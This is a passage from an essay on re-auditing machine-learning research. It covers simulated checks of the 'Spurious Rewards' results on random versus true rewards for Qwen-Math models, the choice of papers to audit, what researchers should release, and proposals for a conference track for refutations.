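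That paper already contains runs with random, majority-vote and true rewards, so we can compare the stand-in with the real model. The majority-vote accuracy in the last column comes from Zuo and colleagues.

| MATH-500 or simulated equivalent | Qwen-Math stand-in | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score (%) | 76 | 49 to 69, depending on the prompt |
| Majority-vote accuracy before training (%) | 80 | 66 |
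| Random minus frozen (points) | −0.2 | +21.4 |
| Majority-vote minus random (points) | +11.6 | +5.7 |
| True minus majority-vote (points) | +0.7 | +2.0 |

The simulator that stands in for the real model does not reproduce the paper's central finding, because random rewards have no effect in it. It matches the real model only in showing a small advantage for answer-key rewards over majority-vote rewards.

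The verdict also depends on setting the stand-in's prior strength to 0.80. The measured majority-vote accuracy is close to 0.65, which Gao also simulated. At 0.65, elicitation makes up 78% of the difference between true and random rewards. This is below the 90% threshold, so Gao's rule would yield no verdict.

The second stand-in represents two quite different models. It starts at about 30%, while Shao and colleagues measured 9.0% for OLMo2-7B and 36.8% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

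A simulation can still contribute to a re-audit by showing that similar gaps between true and random rewards may have different causes, and by producing predictions to test on the original models. It can't confirm or overturn a published result, because nothing in the simulation depends on what happened in the original experiment. Gao nevertheless concludes that better reward design has little value for Qwen-Math-like models at this scale, a claim that needs evidence from the models themselves.

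### Choosing targets and contacting authors

Chandak and colleagues chose popular papers, whose announcements had between 50,000 and 500,000 views on the social network X. These papers are sensible targets because their errors mislead more people, but they aren't a representative sample. A starting score that is too low makes a gain look larger, and surprisingly large gains attract attention. Such errors would therefore be more common among popular papers than in the field as a whole, so the critique can't show how often they occur across the field.

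Auditors can prevent some disputes by contacting the original researchers before publishing a re-audit. A short exchange could settle, for example, whether the prompt in *Spurious Rewards* asked for a boxed answer, or get the auditor access to unreleased weights. The auditor should set a deadline and keep control of the conclusions, so that slow or unwilling researchers can't block the re-audit.

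Yiping Wang, first author of the original paper on the single-example method, is also an author of *Spurious Rewards*, which reran the method. This may help explain why the appendix identifies the entropy loss missing from the rerun and compares the rerun with the official trained model. Involving an original author makes a re-audit less independent, but here it exposed a weakness in the rerun.

### What researchers need to release

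Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to publish their trained weights and the individual answers behind each reported score. Different materials allow different checks:

| Released material | What an outside auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Number of correct answers per problem | Recalculate scores and intervals, and count gained and lost problems |
| Full text of the answers | Try another answer extractor, and find cut-off or missing answers |
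| Weights of the trained model | Change the prompt, temperature, length limit or benchmark |
| Training code, data and settings | Repeat the training with random rewards, other seeds or other models |

Settling the dispute over the random-reward gain requires the model's weights, because stored answers would only show how the model responded to the original prompt. Stored answers would still help, since an auditor could count how many of the starting model's answers were marked wrong despite containing the right result in a form the checker missed.

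Xu and colleagues publish the counts for every problem and checkpoint, along with code that recalculates every number in their paper. They provide the full texts only on request because the files total about 15 gigabytes, and they say the texts matter only to someone who wants to grade the answers differently. That exception is important, because Lyu found that regrading stored answers removed most of the apparent gain on several multiple-choice benchmarks. For studies with this many samples, publishing a random subset of the texts would be a reasonable compromise.

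### Publishing whatever the result

If auditors publish only when a result collapses, published re-audits will make the field look less reliable than it is. Gao therefore promised to submit the paper whatever the verdicts were, and to treat a confirmed result as equally important. This is a good rule, but it had little effect here because both simulated verdicts matched what Gao's theory predicted. Such a promise is most valuable when the auditor runs a real experiment that could go either way.

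A re-audit can also report the conditions under which a claim holds. Wu, Wang and colleagues retested several surprising results this way and found, for example, that training only on incorrect answers helps keep a model's entropy stable but doesn't always improve its accuracy. Findings like this are more useful to other researchers than a pass or fail, and the original authors have less reason to treat them as an attack.

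Auditors have few formal places to publish. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that machine-learning conferences sometimes accept and even highlight flawed studies but have no robust process for correcting them. They propose a track for refutations and critiques, with its own review principles, and include a sample submission that criticises one of the few papers selected for a talk at ICLR 2025.

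NeurIPS published the proposal by Schaeffer and colleagues in its 2025 position paper track. A panel there, *Strengthening the AI Research Ecosystem* (2025), discussed it along with two other proposals, one of which concerned the flood of survey papers written with AI.

The dispute over starting scores shows what such a track could add. A forum reader raised the most important objection to the critique, and the critics answered in the same comment thread, where people who see only a summary are unlikely to find the answer. Reviewers could have raised the objection before publication, and a conference could have printed a reply from the audited researchers beside the critique. The main disadvantage is that conference publication is slow. Shao and colleagues presented their paper at ICML about a year after the first preprint, and a critique that took as long would arrive after many other researchers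 had built on the result.

A track limited to refutations would also encourage auditors to look for failures and discard confirmations. Conferences could avoid this by reviewing a re-audit's plan before anyone knows the result and accepting it based on the quality of its design.
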